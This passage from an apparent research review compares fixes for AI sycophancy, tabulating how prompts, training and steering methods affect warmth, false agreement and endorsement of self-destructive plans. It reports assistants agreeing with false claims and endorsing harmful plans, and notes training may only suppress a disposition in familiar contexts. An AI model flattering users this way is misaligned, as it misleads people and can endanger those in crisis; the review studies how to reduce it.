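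Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed it only in narrow contexts. This fits badly with a simple version of the single-disposition hypothesis, in which one tendency controls both warmth and compliance everywhere. Weakening that tendency in one context should then weaken it in others. But a single tendency may still exist if training leaves it in place and teaches the model to suppress it only in familiar situations.

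### Comparing the fixes

A successful fix would keep the assistant warm, reduce its agreement with false claims and stop it from endorsing self-destructive plans. The table shows how far each fix has met these aims.

| Fix | Warmth kept | False agreement reduced | Endorsement of self-destructive plans reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual prompt (Pulipaka and colleagues) | No, in most models | Yes, in all eight | Not measured |
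| Balanced prompt (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Yes, in all four | Yes, by about half or more | Not measured |
| Guided advice training (Kumar and colleagues) | Tone mostly kept, but less validation | More warranted challenges | Not scored separately, but raters saw more potential harm |
| Training against pressure (Ma and colleagues) | Not measured | Yes, in three of four models | Not measured |
| Steering assumptions (Cheng and colleagues) | Less emotional validation | Little change on facts | Not measured |
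| Retraining for distress (OpenAI) | Not reported | Safer replies to delusions | Safer replies about self-harm and emotional reliance |
| Recognising context (OpenAI) | No change in preference in everyday chats | Not reported | Safer replies in long conversations |

None of these studies appears to have measured all three separately. OpenAI's rules on self-harm and emotional reliance cover more than endorsement, so even its scores measure the third aim only approximately.

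The studies of adaptive-tone training, reward correction and activation capping did not measure all three either. The balanced prompt therefore provides the best evidence that an assistant can stay warm while becoming less sycophantic, although the test scenarios did not specifically cover self-destructive plans. The best evidence that training can make replies to people in crisis safer comes from OpenAI, which did not report whether the replies stayed as warm.
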